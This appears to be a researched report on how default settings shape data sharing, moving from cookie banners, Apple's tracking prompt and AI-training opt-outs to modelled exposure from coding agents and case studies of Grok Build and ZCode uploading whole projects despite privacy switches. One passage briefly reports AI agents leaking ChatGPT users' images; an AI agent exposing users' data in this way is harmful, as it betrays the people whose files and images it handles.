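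Habit also affects these choices. In the first experiment in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), most participants agreed to every request. The paper suggests that daily exposure to banners has trained people to agree, which may have hidden the effect of the designs tested.

Few people use an opt-out that they have to find themselves. The AdChoices programme lets Americans opt out of advertising based on their behaviour. Research cited in *Reconsidering Privacy Choices* found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions went to users who had opted out. That figure counts ads shown, so the share of people who opted out may differ somewhat.

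### Apple's tracking prompt

On 26 April 2021, Apple effectively moved tracking for targeted advertising from opt-out to opt-in, as Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) explain in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* An app must now show a prompt before tracking a user, and anyone who sees the prompt actively chooses yes or no. Users can also block these prompts for all apps, which keeps tracking off.

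Published consent rates range from 4% to about half. IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT* reports the earliest figures, from the analytics company Flurry. Later figures come from two companies that measure app marketing, Adjust and AppsFlyer. IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* gives Adjust's figures, and IT Brief UK reported AppsFlyer's for 2025.

| Measured by | Period | Share allowing tracking |
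| --- | --- | --- |
| Flurry | Soon after launch in 2021 | 4% in the US, 12% worldwide |
| Adjust | May 2021 | 16% |
| Adjust | 2022 report | 25% |
| AppsFlyer | 2025 | Just under 51% in France, 47% in Germany |

The companies count different things, so their figures do not form a single trend. IAPP describes Flurry's 4% as a share of American mobile device users. AppsFlyer bases its rate on how users engage with the prompt. Suppose 60 out of 100 people have blocked all requests and half of the other 40 say yes. The rate is then 50% among those who answered a prompt but 20% among all users. An opt-out setting covers everybody, so it should be compared with the rate among all users.

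Some of the rise is probably real, since Adjust's own rate went up within a year. Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) states that rates have continued to climb and names better prompts and messaging as likely causes. Apps have had several years to improve both. But Apple's wording discourages sharing, according to research cited by Farronato and colleagues, so answers to the prompt are not a neutral measure of preference.

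AppleMagazine's *App Tracking Transparency Cuts U.S. Tracking Rate*, citing Frankfurt-based researchers, reports that the feature reduced the U.S. tracking rate by nearly 55%. AppsFlyer's European figures show much higher acceptance, but about half of users still refuse. If people had left tracking on only because they did not mind it, far fewer would refuse when asked.

### Activity logs

Cookie banners interrupt people, but many data settings are in an account menu, including those that control whether AI products train on users' data. Google's Activity controls, which determine what Google saves about searches, app use, locations and videos watched, are a close comparison.

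*Users' Activity Logs* (Alashwali, 2026) reanalysed interviews with 30 Google users in Saudi Arabia. The interviews took place in August 2021, when Google saved web, app and YouTube activity by default but not location history. Participants logged in to their accounts during the interview and looked at their settings and some of their saved data, so the study is more reliable than a survey that relies on memory. It did not track behaviour over time.

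Most participants had kept the defaults, some for reasons that had little to do with wanting Google to keep the data. One person looked at the settings only when something went wrong. Another was afraid that changing anything might damage their email account. A third did not expect a change to make any difference. Several participants confused their browser history with the log on Google's servers, and thought that deleting the history protected them from the log.

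Most participants also thought that Google kept their data for too long. The default was 18 months for web and app activity and 36 months for YouTube. Users could shorten either period, but many of those who objected had not known that the controls existed. The sample came largely from a university mailing list and the original researcher's social networks, so it can show why people keep defaults but not how common each reason is.

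### Websites that refuse AI training

Website owners face a similar choice about whether AI companies may train on their pages. An owner can refuse through robots.txt, a text file with instructions for the crawlers that collect web pages. Shop platforms and hosting companies often write this file for their customers.

In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3,445,751 Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites for AI-training opt-outs in October 2026. He compared the sites' files with vendors' templates to see who had set each opt-out. The share of sites that refused AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Vendor defaults produced 15% to 78% of these opt-outs, depending on the country.

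Some shop platforms restrict the use of data by default. IdoSell, a Polish platform, blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant changes the setting, and 95.2% of its shops had the block. On Shoptet, a platform used mainly by Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops in these data, 60% to 67% of shops in those three countries had a default line refusing AI training. Very few site owners opted out when they had to turn the setting on themselves. Between 0.32% and 2.09% of sites using Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, had adopted its ready-made opt-out file. Among sites built with Squarespace, 0.19% used the equivalent setting.

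The comparison is observational, and different platforms attract different customers. Cloudflare's low figure misses some refusals because its customers can also block crawlers within its network, which leaves no trace in the file. Shoptet's default was only weeks old at the October count, as the line had appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between mid-August and mid-September 2026. The count therefore measures how widely a new default spreads but is weak evidence of how long it lasts. Most of the remaining Shoptet sites had no such line, and the data do not show whether their owners had removed it.

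The top figure of 78% is probably too high as well. Lawenda took his lists from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which leaves out many sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, vendor defaults accounted for 30% of opt-outs, compared with 71% on his Slovak list. So site owners make more of these decisions themselves than the lists suggest, but a single vendor can still create thousands of refusals by changing one setting.

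### Do people leave settings alone because they do not mind?

Some people do not mind having their data collected. Most participants in the study by Farronato and colleagues accepted cookies even when refusing was just as easy. Trust in the website was the most common reason, given by 38.6% of those who explained why they had accepted everything. Fewer than 4% of participants were unsure what cookies do. Alashwali found that some people valued their saved history and personalised results, and also cites a study in which only 28.3% of smart speaker users had privacy concerns about the device.

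A preference for sharing data cannot explain why the result reverses when the preset does. If visitors to the German shop had kept ticked boxes because they wanted cookies, many of those who saw empty boxes would have ticked them. Indifference could explain the reversal, since people who don't care either way will accept whichever setting they are given.

But Farronato and colleagues found that colour and layout barely changed people's choices, which suggests that people are not simply indifferent. Putting "accept all" at the top raised acceptance by less than four percentage points, even when the alternatives were also greyed out. Acceptance also varied much more between participants than between websites. People seem to have preferences about tracking, but often not strong enough to make them click an extra time. Some of these preferences also conflict. Willis notes in *Why Not Privacy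 by Default?* that most consumers oppose tracking but also want many of the benefits it can bring.

Another reason not to treat inaction as consent is that people often misunderstand what it does. In ordinary browsing, participants closed 22% of the neutral banners without choosing. When asked later what closing a banner did, 52.2% said it rejected cookies and 21.7% said it accepted them. American websites usually treat closing a banner as acceptance. Farronato and colleagues used these answers to interpret the closed banners and estimated that about 30% of users meant to refuse cookies, although participants clicked "reject all" on only 14% of the neutral banners.

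Others think that refusing will block their access or change nothing. Utz and colleagues asked website visitors what would happen if they clicked "Decline". Of the 94 who answered, 28 expected to lose access to the website, and 12 expected it to carry on as if they had accepted. Very few visitors took the survey, so the proportions are rough, but either belief gives people a reason not to decline.

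People are often surprised to learn what a company has saved. Alashwali cites a study by Farke and colleagues in which only 12% of participants said they were "extremely aware" of Google's activity page, and more than a third were surprised by how much data it held. In a study of smart speakers by Malkin and colleagues, fewer than half of users knew that the company kept their recordings permanently. After seeing the Google page, however, participants in the Farke study were more likely to report less concern about data collection and to see it as more beneficial.

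People's general statements about privacy are a poor predictor of their choices. Participants who told Farronato and colleagues that they highly valued privacy were only 7 percentage points more likely to reject all cookies. People may exaggerate their concern, but someone who cares about privacy and closes a banner, believing that this refuses cookies, will also appear not to care in such data. A plain question with two equally easy answers is better evidence of what people want than either their stated values or their inaction.

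Asking for consent takes up users' time. Participants spent about seven seconds on each neutral banner in ordinary browsing. In Farronato and colleagues' model, if every site has to show a banner, users are slightly better off when closing it counts as acceptance, because most participants were willing to accept. This small difference is uncertain because the paper reverses the two belief shares when it describes the model, and the model leaves out any effect of one person's sharing on other people.

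*Designing Consent* estimated that a single choice in the browser, applied to every website, was worth $3.70 more per user per week than the best banner, mostly in time saved. Of the participants, 62.4% said they would prefer such a control. A later version of the paper (Lin, 2026) found similar privacy attitudes and preferences in a separate American sample and a European one.

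## What do default effects predict for agents that share data unless told not to?

If an agent shares data until the user turns a setting off, most users will probably still be sharing after a month, and perhaps after two. The consequences depend heavily on when the data leaves the device. If the agent sends a little each day, every opt-out reduces the total, but if it uploads a whole project in the first session, opting out a week later is too late to stop that upload.

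### A million users over two months

Suppose a million people install a coding agent on the same day and use it daily for 60 days. Data sharing is on by default, and the agent never asks about it. No vendor appears to have published how quickly such users opt out, so this example assumes the same decline as in the search-engine experiment, with 100% of users on the default at the start, 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

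Assume that the share falls in a straight line between these points. It then averages 83% in the first week, 63% in the second and 53% over the remaining 46 days:

(7 × 83% + 7 × 63% + 46 × 53%) ÷ 60 ≈ 58%.

If data flows only while the setting is on, the agent shares data during about 35 million of the 60 million user-days. By the end, 540,000 people have opted out.

Now suppose the agent uploads the whole project in the first session, before anyone has found the setting. All one million users send a project, and opting out later doesn't undo the upload for the 540,000 who do so. A vendor can still delete its copy or leave it out of future training, as Anthropic does with old sessions when a user turns training off. But OpenAI applies the opt-out only to new conversations, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*.

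The table compares this case with four others. Apart from the borrowed decay, the rates are assumptions chosen to show how the result changes.

| Design and behaviour | Projects sent if the upload comes in the first session | User-days with sharing on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-out, borrowed decay | 1,000,000 | 58% |
| Opt-out, faster exit: 40% still sharing after one week, 35% after two, 30% after two months | 1,000,000 | 37% |
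| Opt-out, 30% leave during set-up and the rest follow the borrowed decay | 700,000 | 40% |
| Active choice, half agree | 500,000 | 50% |
| Opt-in, 2% turn it on during set-up | 20,000 | 2% |

The second and third rows have similar user-day totals but differ by 300,000 projects. Opting out early protects against a first-session upload only if the user does it before the upload. Users are more likely to opt out early if the agent shows the control while they are working. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tested a training opt-out in a panel beside a chatbot. At least four participants used it, three of them because it was an easy way to protect their information. Another planned to opt out but decided to keep sharing after reading a description like the one in ChatGPT. The study was too small to supply a rate for the table.

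The 2% opt-in figure is roughly the highest share of website owners who adopted Cloudflare's ready-made refusal of AI training. It gives a default effect of 98 percentage points in the first session and 44 after two months. The active-choice figure is much less certain, since published consent rates for tracking run from 4% to about 60%. Consent to broad agent access may be nearer the bottom of that range. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that $200 in value was not enough to persuade respondents to give an agent unrestricted access to their data.

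### Users who would have agreed anyway

The decay rate borrowed from the search experiment may overstate how quickly people opt out, because hardly any participants had wanted the new search engine, whereas many people are willing to share data. To allow for this, we can keep the estimates from the formula fitted to that experiment and assume that half of all users, attentive or not, would agree to share if asked. The formula estimates that 34% of people never pay attention to the setting and that each of the others has an 82% chance of doing so in any fortnight.

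Under those assumptions, 67% of users are still sharing after two months, and sharing is on for 71% of user-days. People who would have agreed account for 50 of those 71 percentage points, and people who would have refused account for the other 21. After two months, 170,000 people who would have refused are still sharing. If the upload happens in the first session, 500,000 such people have each sent a project.

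An 82% chance that a user pays attention is probably too high for a data setting. People can see which search engine they are using, but data sharing usually changes nothing on the screen. If the chance is 20%, 80% of users are still sharing after two months, and sharing is on for 88% of user-days.

An opt-in design leads to the opposite mistake. If half of the users are willing but only 2% find the switch, the vendor loses data from 480,000 people who would have agreed. That loss matters if the data improves the product, as GitHub argues it does. An active choice would avoid most mistakes of both kinds, if people understand the question.

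### How many people change the settings in AI tools?

The closest thing to a vendor's figure comes from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In its privacy mode, Cursor guarantees that model providers never store a user's code and that nobody trains on it. According to Cursor's *Security*, more than 50% of users have this mode on.

That figure includes people who never chose to opt out, because Cursor turns privacy mode on for every member of a team. Cursor's *Privacy and data* explains that individuals have to switch it on themselves. Suppose exactly half of all users have privacy mode on, including everyone in a team. Then only 17% of individuals have turned it on if teams make up 40% of users, or 38% if teams make up 20%. Cursor does not publish the split between teams and individuals or date the figure, which the programmer Simon Willison was already quoting in May 2025.

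Surveys suggest that few individuals opt out. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant considered four of nine privacy controls. Of those shown the training opt-out, 14% said they had used one in earlier emotional conversations, compared with 46% of those shown the option to delete a conversation. If 14% of the million users opted out on the first day and nobody else did later, sharing would be on for 86% of user-days.

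In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). Only 14.1% knew that they could opt out of training, and 76.5% were not sure, so few of these users could have opted out on purpose. Awareness may have grown since then, and neither survey focused on coding agents or checked participants' actual settings.

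Anthropic, GitHub, Google and OpenAI do not appear to have published the share of users who turn training off. At least three of them have the records to calculate it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) excluded everyone who had opted out of training from its message samples, so OpenAI can identify those users. GitHub kept people's earlier opt-outs when it changed its Copilot policy. Anthropic made existing users choose in 2025 and asks new users at sign-up (*Updates to our consumer terms*, Anthropic, 2025). A vendor could publish the totals without revealing anything about an individual.

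### Features of agents that change the estimate

Agents do much of their work in the background, which gives users few reasons to think about a data setting. Cursor sends requests to its servers on every keystroke to generate suggestions, and may send others to look for bugs. By default, it also indexes the folder the user opens. Every ten minutes, it checks for changed files and uploads them to its servers. The servers turn the files into numerical representations that help the agent search the code. A user who never types a question can therefore send a lot of code.

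Unclear scope should also strengthen the default effect. One participant in the study by Kwesi and colleagues could not tell whether training would affect only their own chatbot or everyone's. Others doubted the switch would work, and 16.7% of all participants thought no control offered meaningful protection. People who think this have little reason to look for the setting, however much they dislike sharing. Those who do look may find outdated instructions. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) describes a user who found that OpenAI had renamed its training switch while the guides still used the old name.

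Splitting settings across products, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Codex, makes a partial opt-out likely. In Cursor, privacy mode and indexing are separate settings, so a user can turn on privacy mode while indexing continues to upload files. Rijo (2026), in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing*, reports an audit in which only six of 30 AI products let users block human review. He also notes that two common protocols, MCP (which agents use to connect to tools) and A2A (which they use to communicate with other agents), have no field for privacy preferences. An agent that passes work to another therefore has no standard way to send the user's refusal along with the data.

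Other features should weaken the default's effect. Programmers are used to configuration files, and many have strong views about private code or have signed agreements to protect it. But technical skill may matter less than concern. Grosse and Ebert looked for traits that predicted whether people removed sensitive details from their work prompts. Answers to one of their questions about concern were a significant predictor, while self-rated technical skill was not. This is only indirect evidence, because removing details is different from changing a setting.

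Press coverage can act as a reminder, and reminders helped some people leave a search engine they did not want. Coverage should cause a burst of opt-outs among users who see the story and have little effect on everyone else. It is also likely to come after many users' first sessions, so it can reduce ongoing data sharing much more than initial uploads.

Ordinary users are probably more likely to keep an agent's default settings than a search engine's, because the consequences are harder to see. For professional programmers, it is less clear which defaults are more likely to be kept.

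### What can happen to the data

A leaked password or access key can cause harm quickly, because anyone who has it can use it until the owner changes it. More than 92% of the people Grosse and Ebert surveyed reported never sharing passwords, bank details or passport numbers with a chatbot at work. That caution offers less protection with an agent, because the agent opens files itself. If 1% of the million projects contained a working credential, first-session uploads would send the vendor 10,000 credentials under the opt-out design and 200 under the opt-in design. Most would probably never reach an attacker, but their owners would have to replace them to be sure.

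A breach exposes whatever data the vendor still holds. At a constant rate of use, five years of retention builds up about 60 times as much data as 30 days. Data may also spread within the company. If the user does not have privacy mode on, Cursor may paste snippets of prompts into internal Slack messages and emails for debugging. Privacy mode reduces the risk but does not remove it, because Cursor still stores numerical representations of indexed code and acknowledges that an intruder could learn things about a project from them.

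AI agents leaked users' data in one documented case. Barrett (2026) reported it that September in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, alongside advice on keeping chats out of training. Opting out would help in such a case only if it kept the images out of the place they leaked from, and ChatGPT's training switch does not remove saved chats.

Stored conversations can also become evidence. A court or government agency can demand a company's records, but the company cannot hand over data it never received or has already deleted. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* warns that governments will seek access to the data AI firms hold. A participant in the study by Kwesi and colleagues worried about courts examining their conversations. Agent logs would be especially revealing because they can record the user's files and the agent's actions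 as well as the user's questions.

Someone who notices that they have shared data by mistake may have no quick way to delete it. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* describes a person who runs Claude Code in a documents folder, forgetting that one of the notes contains a medical record. As of January 2026, its author had found no major coding agent that let individual subscribers delete a single transcript from the company's servers. Subscribers could delete their whole account, or turn training off and wait for the retention period to end.

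### People who never saw the setting

The medical record in that folder could just as easily belong to the user's child. Privacy International asks what happens to the data of a user's family or employer when an agent reads their email and calendar. Grosse and Ebert describe an employee who pastes in a customer's support ticket, including the customer's name, email address and account number. The customer has no setting to turn off and usually cannot know that the vendor has the ticket.

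The exposure calculation counts only users, not the other people whose personal details are in their projects. If each of the million projects held details of ten such people, with no overlap, a first-session upload would send data about ten million people who had made no choice. Even when a user willingly agrees to share, that doesn't establish that these people would agree. This also limits what an active choice can achieve, since it records only the user's preference.

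Employers can protect some of these people with rules, such as Washington State University's restrictions on personal Copilot plans. Such a rule works only if employees know about it and check their settings, while a default that limits sharing also covers employees who never check them.

### What would show these predictions to be wrong

The most useful test would follow new individual users from installation, excluding anyone whose employer controls the setting. If more than half turned off a sharing default within a week without being prompted, the borrowed decay rate would be far too slow. If most of those opt-outs came before the first session, the estimate for one-off uploads would also be wrong.

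A vendor could test the default effect by randomly giving some new users an opt-out version and others an opt-in version. After two months, the share of users who share data should be tens of percentage points higher in the opt-out group. A gap of only a few points would mean that agent users choose their data settings much more actively than people choose cookie settings or search engines.

Sending reminders to randomly chosen users who still share data would test why they keep the default. If inattention is the main cause, a neutral question after a month about whether they want to continue should lead many of them to stop. If almost nobody changes the setting, they are probably content to share or do not believe that refusing would make a difference. A follow-up survey could separate those two groups.

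## What happened when coding agents uploaded whole projects by default?

In 2026, independent programmers discovered that two coding agents, Grok Build and ZCode, packed up users' whole projects and tried to send them to the vendor's cloud storage by default. In both products, turning off the privacy settings that a worried user would probably have tried first did not stop the uploads. Both vendors stopped the uploads within days, but neither appears to have published how many projects it received.

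### Capturing Grok Build's traffic

Grok Build is a coding agent from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (also called SpaceXAI), and runs in a terminal window. In July 2026, a researcher with the pseudonym cereblab tested version 0.2.93 using an ordinary consumer account. Programs like this encrypt their traffic, so a person monitoring the network can see how much data leaves but not what it contains. To read the contents, cereblab used a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent and the internet (*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, 2026). The researcher set the computer to trust the proxy's security certificate, and Grok Build accepted it. The proxy could then decrypt each request, pass it on to xAI, and record its size, its destination and the server's reply.

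In a throwaway project, cereblab put a unique marker in every file, so that any marker in the captured traffic would show which file had left the machine. Some markers were fake passwords in a `.env` file, where programmers commonly keep credentials.

The captures showed two channels. The first carried prompts to the model. When Grok Build read the `.env` file, it sent both fake credentials to xAI. Any cloud agent has to send the text it works on, as cereblab concedes, but Grok Build did not mask the credentials. It also copied them into a record of the session, which it uploaded to storage. A file that the researcher had told the agent not to open never appeared in the prompts.

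The second channel sent the whole project to storage, regardless of which files the agent had read. cereblab tested it on a 12 GB project of random files. The model received 192 KB over five requests, while the storage channel carried 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much, before cereblab stopped the capture. Most of it went in 73 chunks of about 75 MB, and xAI's server accepted every one. The uploads continued after the free account had run out of model requests, so they did not depend on the agent doing any work for the user.

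A smaller test gives better evidence of what data left the machine. In a real project, cereblab planted a marked file and told Grok Build to reply "OK" without reading or opening anything. Grok Build still uploaded a 152 KB git bundle. Git is the software most programmers use to record changes to a project, and a bundle packs the project and its recorded history into one file. The researcher extracted the bundle from the captured request and used it to rebuild the project. The rebuilt project had four recorded changes and 47 files, including the planted file with its marker intact. The test gave the same result on a second, unrelated project.

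The researcher had turned off "Improve the model" for the test with the planted file. Grok Build uploaded the project anyway, and the settings it received from xAI's server still listed uploads as enabled. The switch controls whether data is used for training and had no effect on whether Grok Build uploaded the project.

### What the tests left open

cereblab published a list of things that the captures did not prove, and described other limits alongside the results. The main ones are these:

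- The tests measured transmission and storage, so they do not show that xAI trained on the code.
- The capture of the 12 GB project ended partway through, so nobody saw a project of that size upload in full.
- cereblab did not test whether Grok Build uploads files that the user has told git to ignore.
- Some setting may have been able to stop the uploads, since cereblab did not try every combination.
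- xAI may have described the uploads somewhere. The researcher checked the installation script and quick-start material, but not all of the company's documentation.

The logs of three smaller tests, on projects of 64 MB to about 3 GB, were also lost. cereblab had at first concluded that the large uploads failed and never left the machine, because it used a tool that measured the traffic of a single process and missed the separate process that did the uploading. The captured bundles don't have this weakness, because anyone with a bundle file can rebuild the project from it.

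Another user, commenting under the analysis, reported running an identical copy of the program and finding 339 queued project uploads in its logs. The uploads covered four projects, one of which was the user's entire home directory. Queued uploads may never be sent, so this is better evidence for cereblab's account of the default than for how many files were received. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes a different person who started the agent in a home directory and reported that it uploaded SSH keys (which give access to other computers), a password manager's database, documents and photos. This is a single report, but it is consistent with the home directory entry in the commenter's log.

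Programmers often keep credentials in files that git ignores, to keep them private. The Hacker News, a security news site, states that the bundle left out ignored files that had never been committed, or saved to the project's history, which follows from how bundles work. But the queued uploads in the user's logs were ordinary compressed archives, and a home directory full of photos is unlikely to be a git project. This exclusion may therefore not have protected people who ran Grok Build in such a folder.

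Coding agents can work without uploading whole projects. The Hacker News reports that in cereblab's comparison of several tools, Claude Code and Codex sent no bundle of the project. Gemini sent none while idle, but it reached a usage limit before finishing a realistic task.

### xAI's response

On 13 July the same copy of Grok Build stopped uploading projects. cereblab ran it six more times and saw no storage requests. xAI's server was now sending it a setting that disabled project uploads. Another developer, Peter Dedene, reported the same setting on his account. xAI had changed the default for at least these two users without either of them installing anything, but it did not confirm that the change covered every account or would last.

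This default could change back just as quietly, because the server supplies it. A separate analysis found the upload code still present in a later version, 0.2.99, with only the server's setting disabling it.

xAI first responded on X. It said that it never stores code from business customers whose contracts rule out retention, and told consumers that they could use a `/privacy` command to disable retention and delete data they had already sent. cereblab tested the command and found that it controls retention and does not limit what the agent sends. A person who uses it therefore relies on xAI not to keep the data, because the agent can still transmit it.

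Musk then promised that all user data uploaded so far would be "completely and utterly deleted". By 14 July, cereblab had seen no confirmation that the deletion was complete. Developers may need to replace exposed credentials even after a complete deletion, as Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* points out.

In the same week, xAI published Grok Build's source code and announced that it had turned off default retention for all users from 12 July. Willison found remnants of the upload code, including a function for uploading session records that now only returns an error. Because xAI published everything as a single commit, outsiders could read the current code but not see when the upload feature was added or how it had developed.

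xAI also said in its announcement, "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." A test by the user who had found 339 queued uploads partly supports this. Adding the line `disable_codebase_upload = true` to Grok Build's configuration file blocked whole-project uploads even when another setting was meant to force them on. But few people would look for a setting in a text file after turning off "Improve the model". The same user first reported that two other lines in the file had no effect, then withdrew the claim after realising that settings elsewhere on the computer had been overriding them. If someone who can read the program's logs makes that mistake, ordinary subscribers have little chance of checking their own settings.

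xAI did not say why Grok Build uploaded whole projects. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* criticises the company for not explaining why it took credential files and project histories. Axios lists other things that remained unknown, including how many users were affected, how long xAI had stored the data, whether anyone had looked at it, and how customers could verify its deletion.

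### The archive on ferstar's disk

ZCode is a desktop coding agent from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. In September 2026, a developer who writes as ferstar was freeing up disk space and noticed that ZCode's data folder had grown to more than 700 MB. The folder contained a 313 MB encrypted archive. A status file beside it listed the path of a commercial project ferstar was working on, labeled the archive a "baseline" snapshot, and recorded 564 failed uploads.

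ferstar (2026), in *Inside ZCode*, reconstructs how the archive got there by reading the program's own code. While the user was logged in, ZCode asked Z.ai's server for permission to upload. The server replied with temporary credentials for a storage area at Alibaba Cloud, a maximum size and an encryption key. ZCode then compressed the project, encrypted it and sent it straight to Alibaba Cloud, which notified Z.ai when a snapshot arrived. ferstar also checked the running program's network connections and found that it was connected to Z.ai's server and to two Alibaba storage machines.

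ZCode encrypted the files with a new key, then encrypted that key with a public key it had received from the server. Only the matching private key, which never left Z.ai's servers, can decrypt the file key, so neither ferstar nor ZCode could open the archive on ferstar's disk.

Encrypting data so that only the recipient can read it is a standard way to protect it in transit, and a server that analyses a project has to be able to read it. ferstar's claim that a key only the server can use serves solely to let the vendor read the code whenever it wants therefore goes further than the evidence. But the design fits poorly with a feature for restoring earlier work on the user's own machine, since ZCode would have needed the server's help to open its own backups.

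ZCode had also saved an unencrypted list of what it packed, so the contents are fairly clear. The snapshot covered 42,411 files and about 345 MB before compression. DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the analysis, says that current source code and documents made up only about 13.4% of the snapshot. Git's store of large files made up 56.8%, the objects that hold the project's recorded history 29.6%, and git's logs 0.2%. Because that history can keep material no longer in the current project, the archive could reveal a password that a programmer deleted years ago, internal server addresses, or the names of unreleased features.

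ZCode had two settings that seemed relevant, but ferstar compared them with the code and concluded that neither prevented packing or uploading. One, labelled roughly "optimise experience", controlled whether Z.ai could use data for training. The other controlled only whether the server indexed a repository snapshot after receiving it. ZCode loaded the snapshot component whenever it started, requiring only a valid login. It took snapshots before the user's prompts and after completed tasks, as many as 62 times in one active session. When ferstar deleted the waiting archive, ZCode made another within half an hour. ferstar recommends locking the folder so that ZCode cannot write to it.

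### Which snapshots reached Z.ai

The 313 MB archive, ferstar's most striking evidence, never left the computer. *ИИ для программистов тайно отправлял их проекты в облако* (Antipov, 2026) attributes the 564 failures to a size limit. This is plausible because the server sent ZCode a maximum size each time. A large commercial project could therefore stay on the disk while smaller ones were uploaded. A summary line for *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (Stan, 2026) wrongly describes the 313 MB archive as uploaded, although the article itself says it was still waiting.

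Z.ai's storage appears to have accepted other snapshots. Stan (2026), in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history*, reports that a snapshot of a public project with 538 files reached the server, compressed to about 15 KB. That is about 28 bytes per file, which seems too little for a full copy, so the upload may have contained only recent changes. A blogger, Feng Ruohang, separately wrote that he had seen at least three files being uploaded.

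The most detailed record comes from the maintainer of ZCode WebUI, a community project built around the agent. Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026) describes what the maintainer found after checking 12 project folders. The server had confirmed ten uploads. Two more encrypted files, totalling 177 MiB, were unconfirmed. Three unencrypted lists named files of git history as large as 63.9 MiB. These lists show what ZCode prepared, but don't prove that the files arrived.

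Novaknown also describes a user's report to Z.ai, filed on 18 September, that Alibaba's storage accepted snapshots while the indexing setting was off. That matches ferstar's reading of the code and tests it in practice. These are users' records from their own machines, and Novaknown is a secondary source for them. Nobody outside Z.ai has published a server-side count. The evidence supports the conclusion that ZCode uploaded some projects with their settings off, but not an estimate of how many.

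### What outsiders could check after Z.ai's fix

Z.ai apologised on the evening of 18 September, the day ferstar's analysis appeared. 凤凰网's *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026) reports that the company traced the problem to its "codebase indexing" feature. The feature was meant to build an index on the user's machine for restoring sessions, returning to earlier versions and producing a Repo Wiki, an AI-written guide to a project. Producing the guide could trigger an upload. The feature was on by default at launch. Z.ai said it destroyed the uploaded data as soon as each guide was ready. It also gave every user an extra reset of their weekly usage allowance.

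This explanation covers only part of what ferstar found. The code also took snapshots after ordinary prompts and completed tasks, even when the user had not asked for a guide. DoNews lists several questions the company had not answered by that evening, including exactly which files it had received, why they included git history, and what triggered a snapshot. ZCode's privacy policy mentioned text, files and code that users submit in conversations, but not copies of whole projects made in the background.

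Three days later, Z.ai announced that it had finished its repairs. Version 3.14.0 removed the Repo Wiki and the code that made and uploaded snapshots, and Z.ai published the program's source code. 凤凰网's *被质疑“偷传代码”后，智谱ZCode官宣开源* (2026) gives the results of two outside checks that Z.ai had commissioned. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, found no data in the Alibaba storage area. NSFOCUS, a security firm, confirmed that the storage area had been deleted and found no function in the new version that could take a snapshot or send files out. Z.ai also said that it had kept none of the uploaded code and had never trained on it.

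TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026) adds that the company planned controls to prevent retention in its hosted model service. By 24 September, Z.ai was describing the work as a completed security overhaul, according to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026).

Outsiders can verify more about the new version than about the old one. ferstar examined the new version and confirmed that the upload code was gone, which is better evidence than Z.ai's own assurance because ferstar had no reason to favor the company. The code Z.ai published doesn't include the old uploader, since its history has only two commits and begins after the fix. ferstar's reconstruction remains the best public account of the uploader, and anyone who kept a copy of the old program can repeat that work.

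What happened on the server is much harder to check. Inspectors would find an empty storage area if Z.ai had destroyed each project within minutes, but also if it had kept projects for months and deleted them just before the inspection. An empty storage area also doesn't rule out copies elsewhere. Z.ai promised to publish a full assessment report, which could be more conclusive if it included the storage service's access and deletion records from before 18 September.

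### How the uploads came to light

Neither agent showed the user that it was uploading files. cereblab found Grok Build's uploads by intercepting traffic, while ferstar found ZCode's when investigating why the disk was filling up. The failed uploads probably helped ferstar notice, because they left a 313 MB archive on the disk to be retried.

Grok Build's uploads also left signs that users could have noticed. According to cereblab, it could queue about 3 GB for each prompt, and under load the queue could grow to tens of gigabytes and fill the disk. It also logged the uploads it had scheduled. But a user with a small project and a fast connection would not have seen a full disk or a slow network, and few people read an agent's logs.

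Two discoveries cannot show how common such uploads are. The programmers who made them were better placed than most people to catch an upload, and they were examining software that runs on their own computers. An agent that works in a vendor's cloud already has the project on the vendor's servers, so intercepting the user's network traffic would not reveal a further copy made there. The comparison with Claude Code and Codex is reassuring about those two products as cereblab tested them, but a vendor can change an agent's behaviour through an update or, as xAI did, from its servers.

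### An unused switch and a disconnected one

Research on defaults measures how many people change a setting, on the assumption that the change takes effect. Participants in the search-engine experiment could see at once that their change had worked. People who turned off "Improve the model" in Grok Build got no such confirmation, and Grok Build still uploaded their projects to xAI.

The settings in these two products controlled different things:

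| Setting | What it controlled | Effect on whole-project uploads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok Build, "Improve the model" | Training use | None |
| Grok Build, `/privacy` | Retention | None; it does not limit what the agent sends |
| Grok Build, `disable_codebase_upload` in the configuration file | Transmission of the whole project | Blocked them in a user's test |
| ZCode, "optimise experience" | Training use | None, according to ferstar |
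| ZCode, snapshot indexing | Indexing on the server after upload | None, according to ferstar and a user's report |

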